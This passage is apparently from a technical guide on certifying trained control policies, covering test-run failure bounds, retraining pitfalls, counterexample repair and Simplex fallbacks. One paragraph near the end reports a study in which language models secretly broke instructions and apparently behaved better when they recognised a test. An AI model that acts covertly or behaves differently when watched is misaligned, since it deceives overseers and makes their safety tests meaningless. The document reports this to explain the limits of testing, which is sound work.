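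Assuming that failures are independent is riskier. Suppose the first command still fails 1% of the time, but after a failure the next command fails half the time, perhaps because the brakes are wet. The baseline's risk becomes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the trained policy's becomes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The trained policy is now only twice as risky as the baseline, but the baseline's risk is 2,500 times the original estimate.

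*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for such errors after deployment. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. While the certificate's condition holds, the bets cannot make a profit on average, so the probability that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. An alarm at that level is strong evidence that the certificate no longer applies to the real system. Evidence can build up slowly, though. A car that makes 100 approaches a day would have its first command ignored about once a day, and only then could the program observe whether the next command also fails.

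## Bounding the probability of failure from test runs

Engineers who have no trustworthy model of the traffic can still run the trained policy, on a test track or in a simulator, and count its failures. *Statistical model checking* turns these counts into an upper bound on the probability of failure. It treats the policy and its environment as a black box, so the size of the network hardly matters. But the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution of starting states and traffic as the runs the guarantee covers.

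### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose the policy fails on any one run with probability p. It then completes N independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. The engineers want to show that p is at most ε. If p is really larger than ε, the policy passes with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. They therefore choose N so that this is at most β, the risk of a false pass that they accept:

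(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which means N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 1% and β = 1%, this gives 459 runs. For small ε, N is close to ln(1/β)/ε, or 4.6/ε at 99% confidence.

| Failure probability to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 runs | 459 runs | 917 runs |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 runs | 46,050 runs | 92,099 runs |
| Above 1 in a million | 3.0 million runs | 4.6 million runs | 9.2 million runs |

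*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern for a wider family of methods, in which the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β. Lowering the bound a hundredfold therefore takes a hundred times as many runs, while reducing the risk of a false pass from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number.

A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs passes the 459-run test about 95% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes it from a policy that never fails. In the brake-fault example, the trained policy had that failure risk and the baseline had a risk a hundred times lower, but both would usually pass. With 46,050 runs, the trained policy would pass only 1% of the time and the baseline about 95%. Those runs would take 15 months on the road at 100 approaches a day. Showing a risk of at most one in a million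 would take 126 years at that rate.

The 99% confidence level means that a policy that fails more than 1% of the time has at most a 1% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a policy that passes has a 99% chance of meeting the 1% limit. If a team submitted only policies that fail slightly more than 1% of the time, nearly one in a hundred would pass, and all of those would exceed the limit.

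### Runs that include failures

A single failure does not make the runs useless. If k of N runs fail, Cloete and colleagues find the bound ε by solving

β = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The sum is the probability of seeing at most k failures when the true failure probability is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

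To show a failure probability of at most 1% at 99% confidence, the engineers need 459 runs with no failures, 662 with one or 838 with two. After 1,000 runs, the upper bound at the same confidence is 0.46% with no failures, 0.66% with one and about 2% with ten. The car-following network crashed in 12.7% of 1,000 test drives, so its bound is about 15%.

*Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simpler bound, k/N + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). It also holds when the runs have different failure probabilities, and then it bounds their average. It is much looser when failures are rare. With 459 runs and no failures, it gives 7.1% instead of 1%.

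### Keeping the test separate from the training

Cloete and colleagues take their formulas from the *scenario approach*, which was developed for a harder problem in which the samples also determine the design. An optimiser draws N random scenarios and picks the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. The question is how often that design will fail in a new scenario.

*From Global to Local* (2026) gives a sufficient number of scenarios for convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable:

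N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here d is the number of quantities the optimiser can adjust. For a hand-written controller with two adjustable constants, ε = β = 1% requires 1,322 scenarios. With 13,000 weights, the formula would require 2.6 million. But the formula doesn't apply to neural networks, because averaging the weights of two safe networks can produce an unsafe one.

The engineers can avoid this problem by finishing training before they draw the first test run. The policy is then fixed, so 459 clean runs are enough however many weights it has.

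### Errors that come with retraining

The most obvious mistake is to count runs made with the old policy. Suppose the engineers have 10,000 failure-free runs with the old policy and 100 with the new one. Putting all 10,100 into the formula gives a bound of about 0.05% at 99% confidence. But unless a policy-ratio bound connects the two policies, only the 100 runs with the new policy count, and the bound is 4.5%, about a hundred times as high.

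Testers can reuse the starting states and recorded traffic as long as they rerun every trip with the new policy. But the reuse is invalid if anyone has used this data to train or choose the policy, because the policy may then perform better on those trips than on others.

Choosing a policy by its test results causes a less visible error. Training programs usually save a copy of the network, a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals. Suppose engineers test 20 checkpoints, each in 459 separate runs, and install one that has no failures. If each checkpoint fails in slightly more than 1% of runs, each has almost a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. With 300 checkpoints it is about 95%. Someone who reports only the installed checkpoint's 459 clean runs is claiming 99% confidence, which this procedure doesn't provide.

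Splitting the allowed error among the candidates keeps the total risk of a false pass within the limit. For a 1% total risk with 20 candidates, each test may have a false-pass risk of 0.05%, which raises the number of runs per candidate from 459 to 757. The 1% limit holds even if all 20 face the same 757 scenarios. Picking the best checkpoint on one set of runs and then testing it alone on 459 fresh ones often takes fewer runs.

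Retesting after each failure raises the risk of a false pass, just as testing many candidates does. If the engineers retrain after every failed test and retest with 459 new runs, ten attempts can carry a total false-pass risk of almost 10%. Even without knowing how many attempts they will need, they can limit the total risk to β by allowing attempt number j a risk of β/(j(j + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than β. The first attempt then takes 528 runs instead of 459, the second 637, the third 706 and the tenth 926.

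Extending a test after a failure is also risky. An engineer who sees one failure in 459 runs might add 203 more, because 662 runs with one failure would have been enough. This gives a policy that fails 1% of the time a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from 1% to 1.6%. If the engineer keeps testing until 459 runs in a row are clean, that policy is certain to pass eventually, after about 10,000 runs on average. After one failure in 459 planned runs, the correct bound to report is 1.4%.

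The engineers might also change the network after the test, for example by compressing it to fit the car's computer. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, point out that this invalidates a statistical guarantee, because compression can shift the policy's actions unpredictably. They instead train and test networks that are very small from the start, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units. Forty such policies ran on a microcontroller, each in 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory. Engineers who already have a large policy can compress it before testing it.

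### A test with seeds fixed in advance

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) avoids most of these errors in evaluating three controllers trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty on unsafe behavior during training. A simulated robot had to reach a goal, and the simulator penalized unsafe events along the way. The researchers trained each controller for 10 million steps and kept the final network rather than picking a favorable checkpoint.

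Before the evaluation began, they chose 256 *seeds*, numbers that determine the starting layout. None had been used in development or in an earlier test. They tested each of the three controllers with two ways of drawing its random actions, and divided a total error probability of 0.001 among the six tests.

A run counted as a success if the robot incurred no cost before reaching the goal or completing 500 steps. In each test, between 187 and 211 of the 256 runs succeeded (73% to 82%). Subtracting a Hoeffding margin of 13 percentage points gives guaranteed lower bounds of 60% to 69% on the probability of success. These bounds are low for a safety guarantee, but the calculation is sound.

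Khilji and colleagues also disclose that an earlier study with a stricter definition of success, reaching the goal before incurring any cost, failed to establish even 50% success. They changed the definition after a pilot on 16 seeds, then used new seeds for the final test. The new definition is much easier to satisfy, and in 59% of the successful runs the robot ran out of time before reaching the goal. The guarantee also covers only the average over those 256 layouts, because the researchers did not draw them at random from a larger set.

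### Training until the check succeeds

Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) alternate between training and testing in *SMC-ES*, instead of testing once at the end. Their algorithm, also named SMC-ES, starts with a small set of *scenarios*, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It trains a network with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights, simulates the changed networks and moves the weights in the direction that worked best.

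Once the network is safe in every scenario in the training set, the program draws fresh scenarios and checks them for violations. It adds any scenario that causes a violation to the training set and resumes training. The program stops when a check finds no violations. The resulting claim is that, with 99% confidence, the policy violates its requirements in at most 1% of scenarios.

The researchers also applied the safety part of this check to 25 policies that other developers had trained with standard algorithms. The policies come from a public collection called RL Baselines3 Zoo and control simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To pass, a robot had to avoid states that the simulator defines as unhealthy, such as having fallen over.

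| Robot | Policies tested | Policies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4 | 0 |
| Ant | 7 | 1 |
| Walker2d | 7 | 1 |
| Hopper | 7 | 4 |

Nineteen of the 25 policies failed the check, although their training had rewarded them for staying healthy. One violation is enough to fail, so a failed check does not prove that a policy fails more than 1% of the time. Curcio and colleagues report that a pass requires well over 1,000 clean scenarios in a row. A policy that fails in 0.1% of scenarios would fail a 1,000-scenario check 63% of the time.

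SMC-ES produced a passing policy for all four robots. For the humanoid, the check also supported a minimum reward of 12,240, which is higher than the best average reward among the conventional methods, 11,888. On each of the other three robots, at least one conventional method had an average above SMC-ES's minimum, by up to 56% on Ant. The comparison favours the conventional methods, because an average is easier to achieve than a minimum that holds in 99% of scenarios.

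This method took much more computing than conventional training, which takes 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card. The humanoid policy needed 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or about 10,900 core-hours. Engineers who only want to check an existing policy can skip the evolution strategy and run the test alone.

The paper overstates its result when it says that the humanoid never falls regardless of starting state. A bound of 1% allows one fall per hundred episodes, and it applies only to the simulator's usual distribution of starting states.

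The proof also covers only a single check, but SMC-ES retests after every failure, allowing a 1% chance of error each time. Ten checks could carry a total risk of almost 10%. In practice, the large number of scenarios seems to make up for this. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios has a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 in a row, so even 200 checks would keep the total risk below 1%.

### Larger operating regions and tests on hardware

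A bound on failures is more useful if it applies to many starting states. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use the same loop to enlarge the region of starting states their guarantee covers. They begin with a small region where a simple linear controller is provably safe under an approximate linear model of the system. They train a network that passes the statistical check there, then stretch the region along one axis, retrain and check again. If no network passes, they return to the last one that did and stop stretching along that axis.

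The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a pole balanced on a cart, and 224 times as large for a drone. The difference mostly reflects the number of state variables, which is four for the cart and twelve for the drone. If 6.14 and 224 are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, both regions grew by about 57% along each axis on average.

The researchers compared their networks with four policies trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the estimated percentage of runs with a violation.

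| Policy | Cart, initial region | Cart, enlarged region | Drone, initial region | Drone, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a reward for approaching the goal steadily | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with an adjustable safety penalty | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| Linear controller plus a correction learned by SAC | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |
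| Networks from the new method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mean the check found no violation, so the true probability of failure is at most 1% with 99% confidence. The SAC policies had all levelled off at similar rewards during training, so their training curves did not show that they would fail. Every SAC policy also failed more often in the enlarged region.

The fourth row is closest to the car engineers' situation because it starts from a controller with a proof. In runs from starting states that the proof covered, the system with the learned correction failed 5% of the time on the cart and 15% on the drone. The correction probably caused these failures, but the proof assumed a simplified model, and the paper does not report how often the linear controller fails alone in the same simulator.

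Curcio and colleagues then ran their networks and the linear controller on a real cart and a real drone, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. A network trained with added noise brought the cart to rest in 58 to 86 control steps. The linear controller took more than 900 in five of the six settings. On the drone, the linear controller failed with the fan on, while both networks completed the course.

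These trials are encouraging but too few to give a useful bound. Even if the six settings on the cart had been drawn at random, six runs without a failure would show only that the failure probability is at most 54%, at 99% confidence.

The networks from the first stage of training had also passed the statistical check, but only for the small initial region. In a more realistic simulator, neither of the two first-stage networks finished the drone's waypoint course, and one crashed. The paper concludes that a large verified region is essential for moving a policy from simulation to hardware. The change of simulator could also explain the failures, since the check doesn't cover how a policy behaves under different physics.

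### A proof for each start and statistics over the starts

A test run samples the starting state and everything that happens afterwards. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample only the starting state and use a proof to cover what happens afterwards. Their controllers steer from camera images, so the proof needs a description of the images each state can produce. The researchers train a second neural network to generate these images from the vehicle's position and heading, plus ten random numbers that represent conditions such as lighting.

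For each sampled start, the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps, whatever values the ten numbers take. If it succeeds for V of the N starts, the probability that a new start is safe for K steps is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/β)/(2N)),

with confidence 1 − β. A start that the verifier cannot decide counts as a failure, so loose bounds in the verifier can lower the result but cannot make it false.

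Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts, which gives a margin of 3.6 percentage points at 99% confidence. Their method could therefore guarantee at most 96.4%, even if every proof succeeded. The exact formula for clean runs would give 99.8% from the same proofs. They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft and a lane-following car in simulators, and on a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. Their training method gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three existing methods for safe reinforcement learning.

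The guarantee assumes that every real camera image is very close to one that the generator can produce. Training on many images makes this plausible but does not prove it, and the researchers had only 400 labelled images of the miniature city to adapt the generator. The images were also only 8 by 16 pixels, in greyscale.

After training the policy further, the engineers could keep the image generator but would have to repeat the proofs. They could reuse the same starts only if those starts had not influenced the training.

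### What random runs can miss

The highway network trained with emergency stops completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, which bounds its probability of crashing at 0.46% per run with 99% confidence. This bound is correct but can mislead, because the runs rarely started in the regions where the verifier found unsafe actions. If traffic later puts the car in those regions more often, the bound no longer applies.

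Starting states an engineer picks by hand do not support a bound of this kind, because they are not a random sample. Recordings from a single dry afternoon have a similar problem. They may contain 459 separate approaches, but all share the same weather and road surface, so they cannot show what happens on ice.

A bound ε on the probability of failure, computed from simulated runs, applies only to the simulator. If the probability of any set of outcomes differs by at most η between the simulator and the road, the bound for the road is ε + η. More simulated runs reduce ε but don't change η. To claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 on the road, the engineers would need η to be smaller than that, and they usually have no way to measure it so precisely.

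Wang and colleagues note that a bound on the rate of violations need not account for the worst case. This matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure. If the car's policy wrongly accelerates at a gap of 11.2 m, random traffic may rarely lead to a decision at that distance. But another driver who discovers the flaw can create that gap on purpose, making the failure almost certain.

A bound from test runs also applies to real work only if the policy behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The car's network receives only a gap and a speed, so it cannot recognise a test, but a language-model agent reads text that may reveal one. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions, and the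 rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Only the runs that an agent takes for real work are therefore informative about its failure rate in real work. If an agent passes 459 tests but recognises 90% of them, about 46 runs remain, and they give a bound of 9.5% instead of 1%, provided that the testers can tell which runs those are.

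## What to do when the trained policy fails a check

A check can fail because the tool found a counterexample, because its bounds were too loose to decide, or because it ran out of time. Only a counterexample is evidence that the policy is unsafe, but in all three cases the engineers have no guarantee that it is safe.

### Replaying a counterexample

Suppose the envelope query returns a state with a gap of 11.2 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, in which the network accelerates at 2 m/s². The engineers should first give this state to the software that will run in the car. If that software brakes instead, the verifier analyzed a different controller from the one in the car, and the inventory of changes may show why they differ.

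If the software does accelerate, a simulation from this state ends in the crash described earlier. The engineers should then repeat the simulation with full braking from the start. The gap now stops shrinking at 1.2 m, so the policy caused the crash, not the starting state. If the car crashes in both simulations, the cause may be an error in the simulator, as it was in the highway study, which used coarse time steps.

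A replay that ends safely does not refute the counterexample. On the highway, a forbidden action may cause a crash only when the car ahead brakes hard, so the replay has to include an emergency stop by that car. The policy's car may also never reach the counterexample's state from its permitted starts, which a closed-loop analysis could show. A failure in a statistical test is already a complete run from a permitted start. The engineers should save the run's random seed to reproduce it.

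### Undecided results

The box calculation for the car, for example, included a gap of zero that no run could reach. The engineers can simulate runs from the part of the starting set that led to the suspicious box. If a run crashes, the failure is real. If none does, they can tighten the bounds as described earlier, but the result may still be inconclusive. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can always decide which states are reachable in sufficiently general systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

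After a time-out, the engineers can keep the proofs for the parts of the region the verifier had already decided, and spend more time or use another tool on the rest. If further splitting hardly improves the bounds, a smaller network may help more than a longer search. Until a tool has decided a region, the engineers have to treat it as unsafe.

### Retraining on counterexamples

*SpecRepair* (2021) describes a typical repair loop. A fast search collects inputs for which the network violates its specification. The program then retrains the network on its original data, with a penalty for violations at these inputs. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier checks the network, and any new counterexample starts another round.

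The loop can fail because retraining usually relies on gradient descent, which cannot guarantee that the result meets the constraints (*Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, 2023). *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) shows that the loop may also never end if it uses arbitrary counterexamples, and suggests using the worst violations instead. For the car, those are the states where the network exceeds the permitted acceleration by the most.

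Retraining can damage behavior that was already safe. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, 2023) proposes an algorithm to limit this damage. It protects the starting states from which the controller already succeeds and repairs the controller's behavior from as many others as possible. The algorithm tries random changes to the network, and formal verification then checks the result.

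Engineers who have no model of the environment can look for violations in test runs. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) use a program that monitors each run and issues a warning when the policy's certificate stops holding. The warning can come well before an accident. In the earlier car example, the barrier would trigger a warning one decision after the mistake at 11.2 m, when the cars are still 10 m apart. Yu and colleagues then retrain both the policy and the certificate on the states that triggered warnings, and repeat the process until the program finds no more violations. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee correctness. Engineers still need a statistical test on fresh runs.

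### Patching only the states that matter

Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a repair method that does not retrain the network. It works on controllers that divide the states into cells and choose one action for each cell, so it can correct some cells and leave the rest alone. ReachECO runs a reachability analysis until the computed states touch the unsafe region, then searches backwards for a decision that would have prevented this.

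The car accelerates at 11.2 m, and just before the crash no action can prevent it. The program marks such states as lost and goes back one decision at a time until it reaches 11.2 m, where coasting or braking still leaves room to stop. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of actions that prevents all the failures and stays close to the original policy. The reachability analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

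If the program returns a repaired controller, that controller is proved safe for the stated horizon. If the search gets back to the starting states without a solution, the program reports "unknown". A repair may still exist, because the bounds may be too loose or the program may not have tried every action.

In the car-following experiment, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The table compares it with other repair methods. "Lost states given" means the program received the formula for states from which a crash is unavoidable. Otherwise, it received only the condition that a gap below zero is unsafe.

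| Repair method | Lost states given | Proved safe | Time | Share of policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining, cell-based controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining, ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Local patch, ReLU network | Yes | Verifier could not read the patched network | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only correction | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
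| Retraining for 200,000 steps, ReLU network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

The ReLU rows start from different networks, and the network that received the local patch started out safer than the cell-based controllers. The first two rows give a fairer comparison, in which retraining changed almost the whole policy to fix errors near the braking boundary.

The repairs do not seem to have damaged safe behavior. The controllers' mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, and the proof covers every run from the starting set, including those that were safe before. That set contains about 96% of the closing states from which braking can still prevent a crash. The proof doesn't cover runs from the remaining 4%, which could enter a patched cell. After the 200,000 steps of retraining in the last row, reward fell substantially in some retraining runs, and every resulting controller still had failures in tests.

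Repair can also help when nobody knows whether a violation is real. The simulated car with no failures in 1,000 runs became provably safe after a 42-second repair in which ReachECO changed 39 cells. The test runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the changes probably reduced performance only slightly.

ReachECO cannot repair an ordinary ReLU network, because such a network has no cells with a single action. Long searches also take a lot of computation, and the experiments covered only systems with few state variables.

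### Certifying fewer starting states

If only some starting states fail, the engineers can exclude them and leave the policy unchanged. One of the spacecraft controllers Kresse and colleagues tested failed in 4.4% of runs from a wide circle of starting positions. It had no failures from a narrower starting region, and the program proved it safe there without changing it.

Excluding a state from the starting set does not prevent the system from reaching it later. If the car's policy makes a mistake at 11.2 m, the engineers have to prove that the car never gets there from the remaining starting states. They also need software that prevents the policy from being engaged outside the certified set. After a failed statistical test, they can't discard the starting states that failed and recalculate the bound from the other runs, because they would have chosen the smaller set by looking at those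 results. They need fresh runs from the smaller set.

### Falling back on the baseline controller

The engineers can also leave the policy's flaws in place and let the baseline take over when necessary, a design called *Simplex*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers and install updates safely on critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller without a guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

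A fallback controller is certified only for its *recoverable region*, the states from which it can keep the system safe. The car's fallback controller can avoid a crash from any state with room to stop, so its recoverable region is p > v²/10. The monitor allows the network's action only if the next state will also be in that region. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, and its proof covers the next state.

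The old proof is therefore useful again. The combined controller is safe for any network weights, provided the model holds and the monitor is correct. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for this reason when engineers cannot fully verify a realistic learned system.

### When the switch must happen

The car is 11.2 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. The table shows what the monitor calculates for different proposed actions.

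| Proposed action | Gap after 0.1 s | Closing speed then | Gap needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 m/s² | 10.225 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.025 m | Accept |
| 0 | 10.200 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.000 m | Accept |
| 1 m/s² | 10.195 m | 10.1 m/s | 10.201 m | Switch to baseline |
| 2 m/s² | 10.190 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.404 m | Switch to baseline |

The baseline has to take over at 11.2 m, before the acceleration begins. A monitor that intervened only after the car left the recoverable region would act a tenth of a second too late. If the network has the car coast instead, it keeps control, but the baseline takes over at the next decision unless the network brakes at about 4 m/s² or more.

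The car's recoverable region has a simple formula, but many systems have no such formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses a simulation instead. Before each action, the program predicts the state the network's action would lead to and simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps. The program accepts the network's action if the simulated backup avoids unsafe states and reaches a state from which it is known to stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

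For the car, this means simulating about 20 steps of full braking, until the gap stops shrinking. If N were only 10, the simulated car would still be closing the gap when the simulation ended. The program would count that as a failure and brake, so a simulation that is too short makes the car cautious but not unsafe. Bastani treats a time-out during the calculation the same way.

This approach checks one state at a time and does not have to cover all states in advance, so the backup can also handle unanticipated obstacles. But the guarantee assumes deterministic motion, an exact model of that motion, and accurate perception.

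Engineers who have no suitable baseline can build one. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) approximates the trained network with a simple program, proves the program safe and uses it as the fallback. The proof does not apply to the network itself. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) uses a family of simple linear controllers instead and verifies systems with more than 800 dimensions, though only for linear models of motion.

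### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the network stays switched off after a takeover until someone re-enables it. Bastani's method returns control to the network as soon as it proposes an acceptable action, which can make the car jerk back and forth. Suppose the network proposes full acceleration at every decision from 11.2 m on. The baseline brakes at full force for 0.4 seconds, until the closing speed is 8 m/s. Full acceleration is then acceptable for one step, after which the baseline must brake for another 1.6 seconds.

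*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter condition for returning control to the network than for taking it away. One version simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if the network would not trigger another takeover during those steps. Another requires extra distance. In an experiment with a small rover moving at full speed, the baseline takes over when the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away, but returns control only at 0.81 m or more.

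The network is also retrained while the baseline is in control. It keeps proposing actions, but the program only simulates their effects and gives a large penalty to any action that would take the system out of the recoverable region. Training excludes the baseline's own actions because the network might otherwise learn to imitate its cautious driving.

The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the baseline took over in 456 of these runs, which led to about 71,000 updates to the network. In tests without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions, the number of runs with an unrecoverable action then fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than this retraining. The eight remaining failures show that the rover still needs its fallback.

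### Checking a certificate during operation

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor for barrier functions that are too large to verify in advance. At each step, the monitor uses limits on the possible actions to compute a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen time. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the barrier's conditions, but only along the part of the barrier's boundary inside the region. If a condition fails, a fallback can take over.

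If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds' warning, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. The extra 2ε allows for the time that passes during this check and the next. With decisions every 0.1 seconds and 2 seconds for braking, each check by the car's monitor would have to cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

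The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite with six state variables. A conventional verifier ran for two hours on a barrier network with eight layers of 16 units without reaching a decision. The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. It found violations of that barrier's conditions in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. These violations show that the barrier is wrong in places the satellite might reach, but they don't show that the satellite would have failed.

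The monitor works without access to the policy, so it can stay in use after further training if the limits on actions remain the same. But the guarantee holds only if every check finishes on time, and a low average check time does not show that. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the fallback may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

### What can go wrong with a fallback

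The switch depends on the sensors. If the radar shows a gap of 11.5 m when the true gap is 11.2 m, the monitor allows full acceleration and a crash becomes unavoidable. The baseline uses the same radar, so it can't correct the error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, on the principle that different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail in the same way.

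A baseline used as a fallback may also have less margin than when it controlled the car throughout. In the earlier example with faulty brakes, the baseline first braked at 22 m, so a crash required three failed commands in a row. If it takes over at 11.2 m, one failed command is enough, so at a 1% failure rate, about one such takeover in 100 would end in a crash. The engineers can require more spare distance at the switch, but then the car can't follow as closely.

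Frequent takeovers reduce the benefit of training. In an extreme case from *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety override acted on 80.6% of a simulated pendulum's steps, and the system behaved like a conventional controller. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024), skipping the optimization of the switching strategy more than doubled interventions and tripled the extra running time. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses data from takeovers to repair the policy so that it needs fewer of them, while changing it as little as possible.

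A fallback that works well can hide an unsafe policy. Phan and colleagues trained some pendulum controllers by having the fallback replace every unrecoverable action, with the network learning from the replacement, and trained others by penalizing such actions. When tested without the fallback, the networks trained with replacements chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties never did.

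Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* and concluded that training controllers with a safety filter always risks making them depend on it. They tested each controller with the filter on and off, and engineers should do the same in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests gradually removing such a filter during training so that the network learns to act safely without it.

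### A repaired network is a new policy

Any change to the weights, whether from retraining on counterexamples or from updates during operation, produces a new policy, so the engineers have to fill in the inventory again and return to the first check. The same applies to a patch, which changes the controller even if it affects only 39 cells. Running the new network on the old counterexamples can quickly reveal a failed repair, but success proves little if those states were in the training data.

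With a fallback, the combined controller's safety proof remains valid as long as the monitor, the baseline and the model stay the same. Any proof about the network alone must be redone, as must measurements of its performance and of how often the baseline takes over.

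## Stating the new guarantee and what it leaves out

Suppose the engineers have proved that the trained car policy never crashes in their model, and the policy has also completed 459 clean runs on a test track. They still have to tell other people what these results mean.

### What a proof misses and what an average hides

The proof covers states that tests would almost never reach. If the policy accelerates at a gap of 11.2 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the envelope query finds the error even if the car makes a decision in that state only once in a million trips. But the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as the brake faults that made the trained policy a hundred times as likely to crash as the baseline. Runs with a real car include brake and radar faults at the rate they occur on the track, whether or not anyone anticipated them.

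An exception that hardly matters can also make a proof fail. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the envelope forbids braking at 4.99 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² in the last 2 mm before the braking boundary. A car that braked at 4.99 m/s² all the way from that boundary would hit the car ahead at less than 0.5 m/s, but the verifier still reports a counterexample.

The engineers can exclude such states from the claim, as long as they exclude every state in which the policy breaks the rule. Marzari and colleagues compare tools that map these states. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds. The fastest approximate tool took 0.3 seconds but found only 90.5% of the unsafe region. Its map would help with retraining, but a claim that excluded only the mapped states would be false.

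An average failure probability can hide a situation in which the policy always crashes. For example, a policy might always accelerate and crash when the car joins a lane 11.2 m behind another car while closing at 10 m/s, but be safe from every other start. If one trip in a hundred begins this way, the policy's average failure probability is 1%. A second policy with a 1% chance of crashing from every start, perhaps because of a sensor fault, would have the same average.

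Counting failures in random test runs cannot distinguish these two policies, since each run has a 1% chance of failing under either one. Repeating a failed run from the same start can distinguish them, because the first policy would crash every time and the second would probably not crash again. The difference matters to a driver whose slip road produces the bad start every morning. It also matters if traffic changes. If the bad start becomes ten times as common, the first policy's failure rate rises to 10%, while the second's stays at 1%.

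In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) found the same weakness in simple reinforcement learning benchmarks. Typical controllers with high average rewards still had many runs in which the reward stayed low, and the researchers confirmed with computer-assisted proofs that such runs exist. They warn that an adversary could easily exploit them.

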